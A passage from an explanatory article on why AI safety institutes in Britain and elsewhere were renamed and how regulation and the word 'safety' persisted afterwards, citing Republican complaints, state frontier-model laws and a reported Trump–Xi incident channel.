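The label itself still had some influence. Kraus explains that some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz complained of "so-called 'safety' standards". Britain's institute publicly dropped its work on bias and free speech, the part of its remit most exposed to that complaint. Several of the institutes kept testing models for dangerous abilities. So the change of name may have helped the technical work survive by separating it from the most controversial subjects.

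The new names did not end regulation either. California passed its law on frontier models in September 2025, after both institutes had changed their names, and New York and Illinois followed. The word "safety" has also stayed in use. More than a year after the British institute changed its name, Ferguson still called it the AI Safety Institute. When Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents, the sentences announcing it mentioned neither safety nor security, but CBS News titled its report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
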